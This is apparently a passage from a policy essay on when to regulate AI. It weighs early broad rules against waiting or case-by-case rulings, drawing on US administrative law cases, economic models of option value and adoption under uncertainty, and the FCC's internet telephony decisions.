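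Callander proposes two kinds of remedy. One is to separate market power from politics by giving an independent agency responsibility for AI, since legislators find such an agency harder to pressure. Legislators could create a new agency or, as a smaller step, clearly assign AI to an existing one so that companies cannot choose the friendliest regulator. The other is to shape the industry so that no single firm has all the sources of political power. For example, a government could separate the businesses with the most money from those with many workers and a popular message. Rival firms might then lobby against one another and reveal useful information in the process.

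Assigning authority is an early but narrow decision, because it settles only who will make later decisions. A regulator could therefore accept Callander's diagnosis without accepting that broad rules must come early.

The chapter is a short theoretical argument and does not estimate how long policymakers have before the industry becomes too strong. Growth can also hurt an industry politically. If payment agents empty enough florists' bank accounts, the public becomes less sympathetic to the industry, and banks that have to refund the florists may become a powerful lobby against it. Callander shows a plausible way for regulators to lose the power to act, but finding out how often this happens requires historical evidence.

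### How company practice becomes the standard

If no regulator limits how much an AI agent may pay without supervision, developers will set the limit themselves. Suppose they settle on $10,000 because a lower limit annoys customers. Banks then write that figure into their contracts, and insurers set premiums around it. Years later, a legislative committee asks what limit is workable, and all the available data comes from firms that use $10,000. The committee adopts that limit, or requires "reasonable safeguards" and leaves courts to judge what is reasonable by looking at what companies usually do.

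A paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center makes a similar complaint about digital platforms, arguing that the dominant companies made their own rules without federal oversight. Examples include online privacy in the United States and Google's procedure for geofence warrants.

Company practice can be good, and developers may know more than anyone else about which limits work, but the law doesn't have to copy what they do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most tug owners did not supply radios. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind what ordinary prudence requires. That reasoning is easier to apply when a safer alternative is already on sale, as radios were. If every developer has adopted the same limit and nobody has tested another, a court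 has little to compare it with.

### When abstention becomes a legal argument

For most of the twentieth century, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that it had no power over ordinary cigarettes. Its officials told Congress so in 1965 and 1972. When an anti-smoking group petitioned for regulation in 1977, the agency refused, and it later argued in court that Congress had "acquiesced" in its view. In 1996, however, it declared nicotine a drug and cigarettes a device for delivering it, banned sales to under-18s and restricted advertising. The tobacco companies sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000).

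The FDA lost by five votes to four, partly because of its own findings. It had concluded that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year and that no one could use it safely. Given those conclusions, the majority read the statute as requiring the FDA to ban cigarettes, which Congress plainly did not want.

The FDA's own past statements also weakened its case. Since 1965, Congress had passed six statutes on tobacco and health, covering matters such as warning labels and broadcast advertising, while the FDA kept saying that it lacked authority to regulate tobacco. Congress had also rejected bills to grant that authority. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the six statutes had "effectively ratified" the FDA's position.

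The FDA lost because it had denied having the power, not simply because it had left the power unused. Congress legislated on the assumption that the denial was correct, and the Court read the old statute in light of the new ones. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the government made the same argument about greenhouse gases and lost. The Environmental Protection Agency had claimed authority over those gases as recently as 1998, and regulating them would not have meant banning cars.

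An AI regulator should not deny having a power just because it does not want to use it yet. Saying that it has the power but is choosing not to use it is safer, though not completely safe. The FDA took this approach with laboratory-developed tests, and a federal court in Texas still ruled against it in 2025.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*. The power was recoverable, but only through a new statute passed nine years after the ruling.

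*Brown & Williamson* also helped establish the major questions doctrine. The justices thought it unlikely that Congress would delegate a decision of such "economic and political magnitude" without saying so clearly. Courts later turned this observation into a requirement of clear authority from Congress, which they applied in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Judges are more suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping power under an old statute it has never used that way.

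Delay can make this test harder to pass. A spending cap on payment agents looks like routine consumer protection when the agents are a $50 million business. Once they handle half the country's invoices, the same cap looks like a decision for Congress, because the industry's growth has made it a major question even though the statute hasn't changed.

It is now uncertain how strictly courts will apply the major questions doctrine. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that an emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. Three of them relied on the doctrine, according to King, Farah and Clark's *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes a sharp split over the doctrine's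 role, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) suggests that it now looks "more tenuous". But all six justices agreed that the text of the law did not permit the tariffs, so a weaker doctrine would not help an agency whose statute is a poor fit for AI.

For forty years, under the *Chevron* framework, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Barczewski (2024), in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, explains that judges must now use their independent judgment about what the statute means. This change affects statutes of every size. An agency could once leave a question open, fairly confident that it could later choose among several reasonable answers, but now a court may already have chosen one by the time the agency acts.

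Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges can still give respect to an agency's interpretation of a statute, especially if the agency adopted it around the time the statute passed and has kept to it since. This favours agencies that state their position early. It is less help with AI, because most of the statutes involved are decades older than the technology. Congress could solve the problem by delegating power expressly, one of the possible responses Barczewski lists.

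### Early rulings and the order of cases

An agency that rules on products from the start avoids some of these dangers, but its first rulings will influence later ones. In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Hathaway distinguishes three ways this happens in courts that follow precedent.

The first mechanism is increasing returns, in which each decision makes a similar one more likely. If an agency approves an AI payment agent because it makes fewer errors than a bookkeeper, the next developer will run the same comparison, and staff will become skilled at checking it. The agency may never start testing how agents interact with one another.

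Hathaway also describes an evolutionary pattern in which long stable periods end in bursts of change, but even those changes build on what came before. So a crisis might lead the agency to tighten its bookkeeper test when replacing the test would have been better.

The third is sequencing, meaning that the order in which questions arrive can determine the final answer. Suppose three commissioners must decide who pays when an agent sends money to a fraudster. They rank the options as follows:

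| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner A | Developer always pays | Developer pays if careless | Customer pays |
| Commissioner B | Developer pays if careless | Customer pays | Developer always pays |
| Commissioner C | Customer pays | Developer always pays | Developer pays if careless |

Suppose the commissioners first choose between "always pays" and "pays if careless". A and C vote for "always pays". In a later case the choice is between "always pays" and "customer pays", and B and C vote for "customer pays". If the first choice had instead been between "pays if careless" and "customer pays", A and B would have chosen "pays if careless", which would then have lost to "always pays". The commissioners hold the same opinions in both histories but end up with opposite rules. The order of cases has this effect only if they treat a rejected option as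 closed, as precedent encourages them to do.

Hathaway concludes that courts should consider following precedent less strictly where path dependence is especially harmful. Agencies can already change course more freely than courts, provided they explain why. Sourgens (2016), in *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, defends the slow method, arguing that building on precedent lets the law make lasting improvements step by step. Like the example of the confession cases before *Miranda*, that defence suits slow-changing fields better than AI.

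### Broad rules harden too

Defenders of narrow decisions can accept nearly all of this and use it to argue against early rules, because companies invest in compliance just as they invest in products. After a general rule takes effect, developers redesign their software around it, auditors build businesses checking compliance with it, and other laws begin to refer to it. Bell's *Path Dependence and Legal Development* argues that the scope for legal change depends heavily on how many parts of the law rely on the existing approach. More parts of the law will usually rely on a broad rule than on an order about one product.

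Once an agency issues a rule, it may find the rule very hard to revise. Legal scholars call this problem ossification. McGarity (1992) argued in *Some Thoughts on “Deossifying” the Rulemaking Process* that rulemaking had become so loaded with extra procedures, required analyses and outside review that its advantage over case-by-case decisions was no longer obvious. Amendments must go through the same steps, so an agency that guessed wrong in the first year may have to enforce the mistaken rule for many years.

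Repealing rules can also be slow. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out to delete old rules in 2025, TechFreedom (2025), a technology think tank, advised it to seek public comment when in doubt, because people might be relying on those rules. The Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* is sceptical that procedural requirements stifle useful regulation. These requirements also protect the public from hasty rules.

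*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) found only mixed and fairly weak support for the thesis in federal rules from 1950 to 1990, and noted that leading scholars had embraced it without serious empirical testing. But the data end before McGarity wrote, and an agency that issues new rules quickly may still struggle to amend old ones.

Regulatory capture strengthens the reply. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies organise more easily than the public, as Dickinson also observes, and can then use the state's power to keep out competitors, which they could not do alone.

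Suppose a general rule requires a $3 million audit before anyone may sell a payment agent. The audit would cost $10 per customer for a developer with 300,000 customers, but $3,000 per customer for a new company with 1,000. The large developer may have opposed the rule, but once it has paid for its audit, it has reason to defend the requirement. Callander's argument about early entrants also supports this point, since a broad early standard gives them something to capture.

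Acting early also carries a legal risk when the statute may not give the agency the power it claims. If the agency issues a sweeping AI rule and loses in court, a binding ruling will settle that open question against it. The FDA's tobacco rule failed partly because the agency had waited so long and partly because it then claimed so much authority at once.

### Threats as a middle course

In *Agency Threats* (2011), Columbia law professor Tim Wu proposes an option between writing rules and doing nothing. He argues that when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, an agency can do better by threatening to act. The agency would use a warning letter, speech or private meeting to tell companies which conduct may bring enforcement or a new rule. Wu thinks such threats are much harder to justify in settled industries.

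Wu's argument for agency threats resembles the case against simply waiting. Brito (2014) quotes it at length in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* before attacking it. Wu argues that a formal rule would probably last a long time despite resting on poor information, while ignoring the industry risks letting its norms and business models develop "without any public input". An agency's threat can influence those norms while they are forming, and the agency can withdraw it if it proves mistaken.

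Wu's main example is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC. Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' freedom to reach the applications they chose. The next year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet phone calls. Within a month the company agreed to stop and pay $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing.

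Brito replies that Wu offers a false choice. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or begin a rulemaking and later abandon it. Regulators who know too little to write a good rule also know too little to issue a good threat, and companies will change their behaviour in response to either. A company that receives a threat often has no decision it can challenge in court. Brito blames such threats for the closure of the company behind Buckyballs, a magnetic desk toy, though the safety agency was responding to reports that children had swallowed the magnets and suffered intestinal blockages.

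Threats also depend on the good faith of the person making them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Time for Broadcasters to Call the FCC's Bluff* accuses a later FCC chairman of using them against disfavoured broadcasters. A threat also cannot give an agency legal power it lacks. In 2010, a federal court threw out the FCC's attempt to enforce its internet principles against Comcast. In January 2025, another court cited *Loper Bright* in striking down the agency's latest net-neutrality rules. Powell's speech influenced the industry for a time but left the legal question open for two decades.

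A public warning with published reasons could keep AI companies from treating their own practice as settled. Brito's inquiries would teach the agency more and leave a record that others could check. Neither would do much about customers who have already reorganised their businesses.

### What has to be compared

Path dependence alone therefore favours neither narrow decisions nor broad rules. Sourgens quotes the legal scholars J.B. Ruhl and James Salzman, who warn in a passage about adapting to climate change that both intervening and "sitting back and watching the drama unfold" may become "sticky". A regulator has to ask which error would be harder to undo, and who would gain power before anyone could correct it.

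How easily a mistake can be corrected depends largely on who would resist the correction. Every developer will lobby to raise the $2,000 payment cap if it proves too strict, but developers and their customers will both resist a new cap if having none proves too lax, so the early cap is probably the easier mistake to fix. The largest developers benefit from the $3 million audit, however, and will fight to keep it even if it catches nothing. An early rule is therefore safer when its costs fall on established companies than when they fall mainly on companies that do not yet exist.

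Waiting without taking any other action tends to strengthen the fastest-growing developers. A broad rule may strengthen the same developers if only they can afford to comply, while case-by-case rulings favor companies that can choose which products to submit first. An agency that expects its position to weaken has good reason to secure its legal authority and access to information early, even if it is far from ready to decide what companies may sell.

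## What economic models say about waiting, learning and irreversible harm

Securing legal authority or information early is costly, and the regulator may never need either. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the harm is, what a rule would cost and how much the regulator will learn in the meantime. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, when their examples were forests and lakes.

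### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much it is worth left alone. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the owner would estimate the land's average value if developed and if preserved, and choose the option with the higher value. But clearing a forest is irreversible, whereas an owner who preserves it this year can still clear it next year. If the owner will know more by then, preserving the forest has an extra benefit, called option value, which is the chance to use that knowledge. Environmental economists often call it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from a related idea. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result, also in 1974.

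The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a guide for governments, gives the example of a forest that may or may not contain valuable genetic information. Preserving it for good is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while waiting one period and then clearing it for farming is worth 140 either way. An owner who waits to find out can preserve the forest if it has the information and clear it if it doesn't, which yields 320 or 140 instead of the 320 or 60 from committing to preservation today.

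Option value arises only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance of learning more. Even someone who cares only about average outcomes gains from waiting, so option value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if waiting will not reduce the uncertainty.

Few researchers have measured how large option value is, and their results vary. The OECD describes work by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to other countries. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake, Iowa. Respondents implicitly wanted a discount for deciding now instead of waiting a year to learn more, and it came to over 75% of the average amount they would pay.

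### Rules and harms can both be irreversible

Opponents of early AI rules can use the same argument. A company that redesigns its payment agent to comply with a rule can't recover the money it spent if the agent turns out to be harmless. On this view, adopting the rule is irreversible, like clearing the forest, so the regulator should wait.

In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) describe a case in which option value favours acting early rather than waiting, because the irreversible mistake is a failure to act. When nutrients from sewage build up in a lake, algae multiply and the trout decline. After the sewage stops, the algae recede slowly, and the trout may never return because another species has taken their place. An authority that controls the pollution can let it resume if the lake turns out to have been safe, but if it waits and the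 trout disappear, building a treatment plant later may not bring them back.

Nobody can get back the money spent on an unnecessary treatment plant either. Most real problems involve irreversible losses from both acting and waiting, as the OECD says of climate change, where both the spending and the warming may be permanent. Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs and political inflexibility often outweigh irreversible environmental damage, which favours weaker environmental policy. The same may not be true of AI, although AI rules can also be hard to repeal.

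The original result is also simplest when the choice is all or nothing, whereas regulators usually choose how strict to be. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for keeping options open holds in more situations than economists had generally recognised. But it can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between the present and the future.

### A worked example

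Suppose a regulator is considering a broad rule for payment agents. All the figures below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

- The technology is seriously harmful with probability p = 0.2. Otherwise it does no harm.
- If it is harmful and nobody regulates it, the harm is H = 300.
- The broad rule costs C = 30 whether or not the technology is harmful. If the regulator adopts it now, it prevents all the harm.
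- If the regulator waits, it will eventually learn the truth, but a share d = 0.1 of the harm will already have happened.
- The regulator can then still adopt the rule with probability q. This may be well below 1, because by then the industry may have gained political allies or a court may have limited the regulator's powers.

Adopting the broad rule now costs 30. Never regulating costs 0.2 × 300 = 60 on average.

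Waiting costs nothing if the technology is harmless. If it is harmful and the regulator can still act, society bears 30 of early harm and then pays 30 for the rule, 60 in all. If the regulator can no longer act, society bears the full 300. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

p[q(C + dH) + (1 − q)H]

If the regulator is certain to be able to act later (q = 1), waiting costs 12, which is 18 less than the broad rule. This difference is the option value. It exists because the regulator pays for the rule only in the one case in five where it is needed.

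If the regulator has only a 50% chance of being able to act later (q = 0.5), waiting costs 36, which is more than the broad rule costs. The two options cost the same at q = 0.625. So a regulator that thinks it has a 60% chance of still being able to act later should adopt the rule now, even though it believes the technology is probably harmless.

The speed of the harm also matters. Even with q = 1, waiting leads to greater losses than the broad rule if more than 40% of the harm happens before anyone recognises it.

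Suppose we add a preparatory measure, such as a duty to report wrong payments, that costs 5 and raises q from 0.5 to 0.9. The total expected cost is then 5 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 300) = 21.8.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never regulate | 60 |
| Bare waiting, q = 0.5 | 36 |
| Broad rule now | 30 |
| Preparatory measure, q = 0.9 | 21.8 |
| Bare waiting, q = 1 | 12 |

The preparatory measure does well here because it is cheap and raises q enough. If it raised q only to 0.7, the broad rule would be cheaper. If companies filed reports that nobody read and q stayed at 0.5, the total would be 41, which is higher than for waiting alone. A regulator that defends a reporting duty as a way to keep its options open should therefore be able to explain how the reports would help it act.

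The result also depends on p, the chance of harm. The preparatory measure has a lower expected cost than both the broad rule and bare waiting at q = 0.5 only if p is between about 5% and 30%. Below that range, preparation isn't worth its cost of 5 units, and above it, the regulator should adopt the broad rule.

The example so far has treated the broad rule as permanent. If the regulator could instead repeal it once the technology proved harmless, repeal might save 20 of the 30 units. The rule would then cost 14 on average if repeal were certain in that case, almost as little as waiting with q = 1. With an even chance of repeal, it would cost 22, about the same as the preparatory measure. A sunset clause can therefore make an early rule much less costly, provided someone can still learn whether the technology is harmless while the rule restricts its use.

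### When nobody knows the probability

Under deep uncertainty, nobody can show that p, the chance of harm, is 0.2. A commissioner who puts it at 3% would choose bare waiting, one who puts it at 20% would choose the preparatory measure, and one who puts it at 50% would want the broad rule. Even if they agreed on every other number, they would have no way to settle the disagreement.

One response is to choose without using a probability at all. The regret of a choice is how much more it costs than the best available choice would have cost. A cautious regulator can work out the largest regret that each choice could produce, whatever p turns out to be, and pick the choice for which that figure is smallest. With the numbers above and q = 0.5 for bare waiting, the largest regrets occur when the technology is certainly harmless or certainly harmful:

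| Choice | Cost if p = 0 | Cost if p = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rule now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Preparatory measure | 5 | 89 | 59 |
| Bare waiting | 0 | 180 | 150 |

If the regulator refuses to estimate p at all, it should adopt the broad rule, which at worst wastes 30 units on a harmless technology. With the preparatory measure, it may lose 89 units when the rule would have limited the loss to 30, because the rule comes late and still has a one-in-ten chance of never coming. If the regulator trusts the 20% estimate, it should prepare instead.

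That reversal is awkward for anyone who thinks deep uncertainty obviously favours small steps, but it depends on the numbers assumed. The preparatory measure has the smallest maximum regret if the regulator can rule out any chance of harm above 65%, or if the broad rule costs 60 instead of 30. Many people would also reasonably object that maximum regret gives as much weight to the possibility that harm is certain as to the possibility that there is none.

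Regardless of the criterion, the preparatory measure has the advantage of never being the most expensive of the three choices, whatever the value of p. This is close to what Lempert and colleagues mean by a robust strategy, although the result still assumes that the measure raises q to 0.9.

An unknown probability is therefore not a sufficient reason for any policy. An adviser who recommends waiting, preparing or regulating on that ground should also say which futures they have ruled out and how they compare the rest.

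### Learning by waiting

In the worked example, the regulator learns the truth just by waiting. Economists who have modelled AI regulation disagree about whether this is realistic, so they give opposite advice.

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many industries. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which means that it turns out to have very harmful uses at some unknown date. The more capable it is, the more damage it does. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back.

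Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one lowers the probability that it is. A numerical example in the 2023 working paper starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assumes that, if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes's rule, that chance would fall to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

The best plan is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where misuse would do the least damage. The rest follow as the fear recedes, slowly at first and then faster. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries using the technology can't switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years.

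If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The damage grows along with the technology's capabilities, and most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. The result depends on damage being large and hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the real values of their parameters are very uncertain, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts.

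Unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform may profit from AI-generated disinformation that does terrible damage to democracy. A separate tax for each industry could correct this, but the regulator would need detailed knowledge of the damage in each one. Barring only the most dangerous industries from using the technology until a set date is cruder, but still better than doing nothing.

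That policy falls between a narrow decision and a broad rule because it restricts only some uses. The regulator still has to know which uses are the most dangerous.

### Learning by doing

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a year without harm is equally reassuring however many companies use the technology. They assume this mainly for simplicity, but add that people may recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing, in which harm is discovered only through use. The chance of discovering it in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

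Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each period. There is a 28% chance that it also does damage of 40 in each period. Its expected damage is 11.2 per period, more than its benefit, so a planner who thought they would learn nothing more would never adopt it.

Now suppose everyone adopts the technology for one period, then abandons it if it proves harmful. The first period loses 1.2 on average. In the second period, the technology has a 72% chance of being safe and delivering its benefit of 10, which adds 7.2 on average. Without discounting the future, the full-scale trial has an expected net benefit of 6. A planner who expects the technology to do more harm than good should still want people to use it, because a trial is the only way to find out whether it is safe.

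The conclusion changes if adoption is irreversible. The full-scale trial then loses 2.4, because society must keep the technology in the second period even if it proves harmful. A trial covering 40% of the economy still gains about 0.3. It is less likely to reveal the harm, but it leaves less of the economy stuck with the technology.

The general results compare a planner who can learn with one who can't. An optimist here would adopt the technology based on current evidence, and a pessimist wouldn't.

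| How planners learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| By waiting | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about whether people learn about a technology as time passes or only by using it. If knowledge comes with time, a regulator who slows adoption gives up some benefits but loses no information. But if people learn only through use, a pause also stops the learning, so it delays the regulator's decision without improving it.

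Both kinds of learning apply to payment agents. Tests before release can measure how often an agent misreads an invoice, but not how millions of agents will affect one another. Gans makes a similar point about education, where a short trial might show that AI makes assessment harder and discourages students, but miss the benefits of personal tutoring that appear only over several years.

Gans's case for speed also depends on the assumption that small trials reveal little. In the model, using the technology in 1% of the economy gives a 1% chance of discovering the harm. If careful monitoring of a few hundred firms would reveal most problems, there is much less reason to hurry. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study beta testing of this kind, which can reveal harm without wide adoption.

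This gives narrow rulings an advantage over simply waiting. A regulator that approves one payment agent for 500 firms, on condition that the developer reports every error, learns from its use while keeping the damage small. If the regulator waits, either the product stays off the market and nobody learns from its use, or it spreads and people may discover its harms only when it is too late to reverse adoption.

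### When the company knows more than the regulator

Neither model includes a company that knows more than its regulator, which is the usual situation in AI. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a company develops a technology step by step and learns privately about its dangers. The company is keener to continue than the public would be, perhaps because it collects much of the gain and bears only part of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, or how fast, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result across all the ways the company's knowledge could develop.

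The proposed policy is a fixed fee for taking part, no charge for each further step, and a hard quota on how far development may go. Below the quota, the company is free to respond to what it learns. If it stops after bad news, the regulator can be confident that stopping was right, because the company is keener to continue than the public, and news bad enough to deter it would also have deterred the public. A charge for each step could distort the company's decision about whether to stop.

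The quota protects against "weak optimism". Suppose a developer has 50,000 customers and has had no disasters. Each quiet month makes it a little more confident, enough to keep expanding for its own profit but not enough to justify the risk to everyone else. If the danger is a rare catastrophe, such as every agent emptying its account on the same day, the months before it will look quiet too. In the model, worst-case losses can be unlimited without regulation and under many simple taxes, but a hard quota limits them.

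A fixed quota would eventually hold back a safe technology, so a regulator that is also learning should adjust it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the quota should change only when the regulator's own beliefs change. A developer's growing confidence justifies raising it only if the developer can show the regulator evidence that changes the regulator's beliefs too. The regulator therefore has a strong reason to obtain test results and incident reports, since without them it would have to keep the quota low or raise it on trust.

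### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) then combined both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*, where a company learns by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass at the same scale. Some facts emerge only when both have happened. For example, a side effect may take years to appear even after many people have started using a product. Scaling up is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays the benefits.

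They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology in each period and so limits how fast it can grow. The regulator works out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The cap follows that path, which changes as evidence arrives. For payment agents, the regulator might allow 10,000 client firms this year. Next year it might allow 40,000 if the error reports were good, or keep the limit at 10,000 if they were not.

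The company is always free to go slower than the speed limit, whether because it has private evidence of danger or because it wants to stay small until it knows more. Since it is more willing to take risks than the public, society also benefits on average when it holds back. The speed limit therefore gives the best worst-case guarantee whatever the company knows, and for a wide range of preferences it might have.

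The adaptive speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator will have no reason to abandon it later. If a regulator announced a harsh penalty that it would no longer want to impose when the time came, companies that foresaw this could ignore the threat or change their behaviour to get a softer policy. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both avoids this problem and gives the best guarantee.

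Slow growth can also give people time to develop safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a harmful technology may become safe over time, but less readily at a large scale. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, though the regulator has to account for this effect of scale when setting the cap.

A speed limit covers every company, but like a narrow decision, it settles less than a permanent rule because it leaves open how large the technology may eventually become. Unlike simply waiting, it requires the regulator to have the power to measure and restrict growth from the first day.

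Koh and Sanguanmoo do not argue that governments should impose such a limit now. In June 2026 they wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. But a precaution can be the right choice even if it later proves unnecessary. In the worked example, the broad rule turns out to be unnecessary four times out of five, yet it is still better than waiting with an even chance of acting later.

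### What the models leave out

All four models start with an agreed probability that the technology is harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat the company's future knowledge as deeply uncertain but give the company and the regulator the same initial estimate of the danger. None of the models helps commissioners who disagree about whether that estimate should be 3% or 50%.

The models also assume that rules work. In both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's papers, the penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite, so no company exceeds it. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that how to monitor and enforce a speed limit is an open question. In the worked example, weak enforcement removes much of the benefit of acting early. If the broad rule stops only four-fifths of the harm it was meant to stop, adopting it now costs 42, while bare waiting with q = 0.5 costs 41.4. The preparatory measure is still the cheapest at 31.5,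 but a regulator choosing between the other two would have little reason to prefer either.

Rival states cause a similar problem. The models have one authority for the whole economy, but a real regulator can't stop foreign companies from developing AI, and some of the resulting harm may cross borders. Gans points out that what one country learns can also spread to others. If one country can watch another's trial without bearing the risk, each has a reason to let the other go first, and both may learn too little.

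The most important thing these models leave out, for a regulator considering waiting, is lobbying. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each industry's chance of being unable to switch back is the same whether the technology has spread to 1% of the economy or 90%. If Callander is right that an industry gains political power as it grows, that chance should rise with adoption, and early adoption is more dangerous than their model implies. Gans's argument for learning by doing is also weaker if the regulator may be unable to act on what it learns. In the example above, the full-scale trial is worthwhile only if the regulator has at least a 29% chance of being able to withdraw a harmful technology.

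Adaptive limits are especially exposed to lobbying because the regulator has to defend the cap at every review, against an industry that has usually grown since the last one. A time-consistent cap is one the regulator will still want to keep, but a legislature can overrule the regulator. If the legislature raises the cap too far, a correction may come too late, because companies will already have grown to a scale that is hard to reverse.

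## Four regulators that waited or ruled case by case

The worked example used an invented probability that a regulator could still act later if it waited. Real agencies have also risked being unable to act later. Three in the United States put off a general rule for something new, and a fourth wrote general rules for a few years and then largely stopped. Their orders and reports show what they expected to happen in the meantime.

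### Internet telephony

Internet telephony, or VoIP, carries phone calls as packets of data. US law divides communications services into two categories, and VoIP does not fit clearly into either. A telecommunications service passes on what the customer sends without changing it, and its provider has duties such as connecting with rival networks. An information service stores or processes data, and its provider has almost none of those duties.

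The FCC had avoided classifying internet calls since 1998, when it told Congress that some of them looked like telecommunications but declined to rule without a fuller record on individual services. US West, a phone company, asked for a decision in 1999. The agency took no action, and the company withdrew its request two years later. In 2004, the FCC ruled on three services in nine months.

In February 2004 the FCC considered Free World Dialup, a free service whose members called one another over broadband. *Petition for Declaratory Ruling that pulver.com's Free World Dialup is Neither Telecommunications* (2004) classified it as an information service. The ruling did not cover calls that touched the ordinary phone network or anything the company might do later. Some phone companies wanted the FCC to finish a general rulemaking first, but it replied that such a discrete service did not require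 one. Commissioner Copps objected in *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps, Dissenting* that "we leap before we look", because nobody had worked out what the decision meant for public safety or the police.

The April case had the opposite outcome. AT&T was converting long-distance calls to internet format midway and back again before they arrived. Customers used ordinary phones and noticed nothing. AT&T argued that it no longer owed local phone companies the usual fees for using their lines. The FCC held in its order on AT&T's petition (2004) that this was still a telecommunications service and that the fees applied. It added that it might take a fundamentally different approach in the general rulemaking, which it had opened in March.

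Powell (2004), in *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell*, praised the AT&T decision for its "very narrow grounds". He had good reason to want a decision, because without one any carrier could escape its obligations by "dropping a little IP in the network". Copps (2004), in *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, agreed with the result but thought the FCC had helped cause the problem. The FCC's vague remarks since 1998 had encouraged start-ups to build businesses assuming they would not owe the fees. Now the local companies could sue them for years of back payments, and the order did not address whether that would be fair.

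The November case mattered most. Vonage sold a replacement for the home phone that worked over any broadband connection, and it had more than 275,000 subscribers. Minnesota had ordered it to follow the state's rules for telephone companies, including one that required state approval of a plan for 911 service comparable to the local phone company's. In *Vonage Holdings Corporation Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2004), the FCC blocked Minnesota's order and announced that it would block similar rules in other states. It did not decide which regulatory category Vonage belonged in or which federal rules, if any, applied to it.

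This decision was narrow as a statement of federal law but very broad for the fifty states, because the FCC left its own question open and stopped anyone else from answering it. Copps (2004), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, complained that the agency was "checking off business plans as they walk through the door". He listed governors, mayors, consumer groups and 911 directors who had asked for a general framework instead.

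On emergency calls, the FCC relied largely on Vonage. It wrote that it fully expected Vonage to keep developing a 911 service, and noted that a federal court in New York had ordered the company to maintain its existing one. Based on information from Vonage, the FCC also accepted that customers were "fully aware" of the service's limits.

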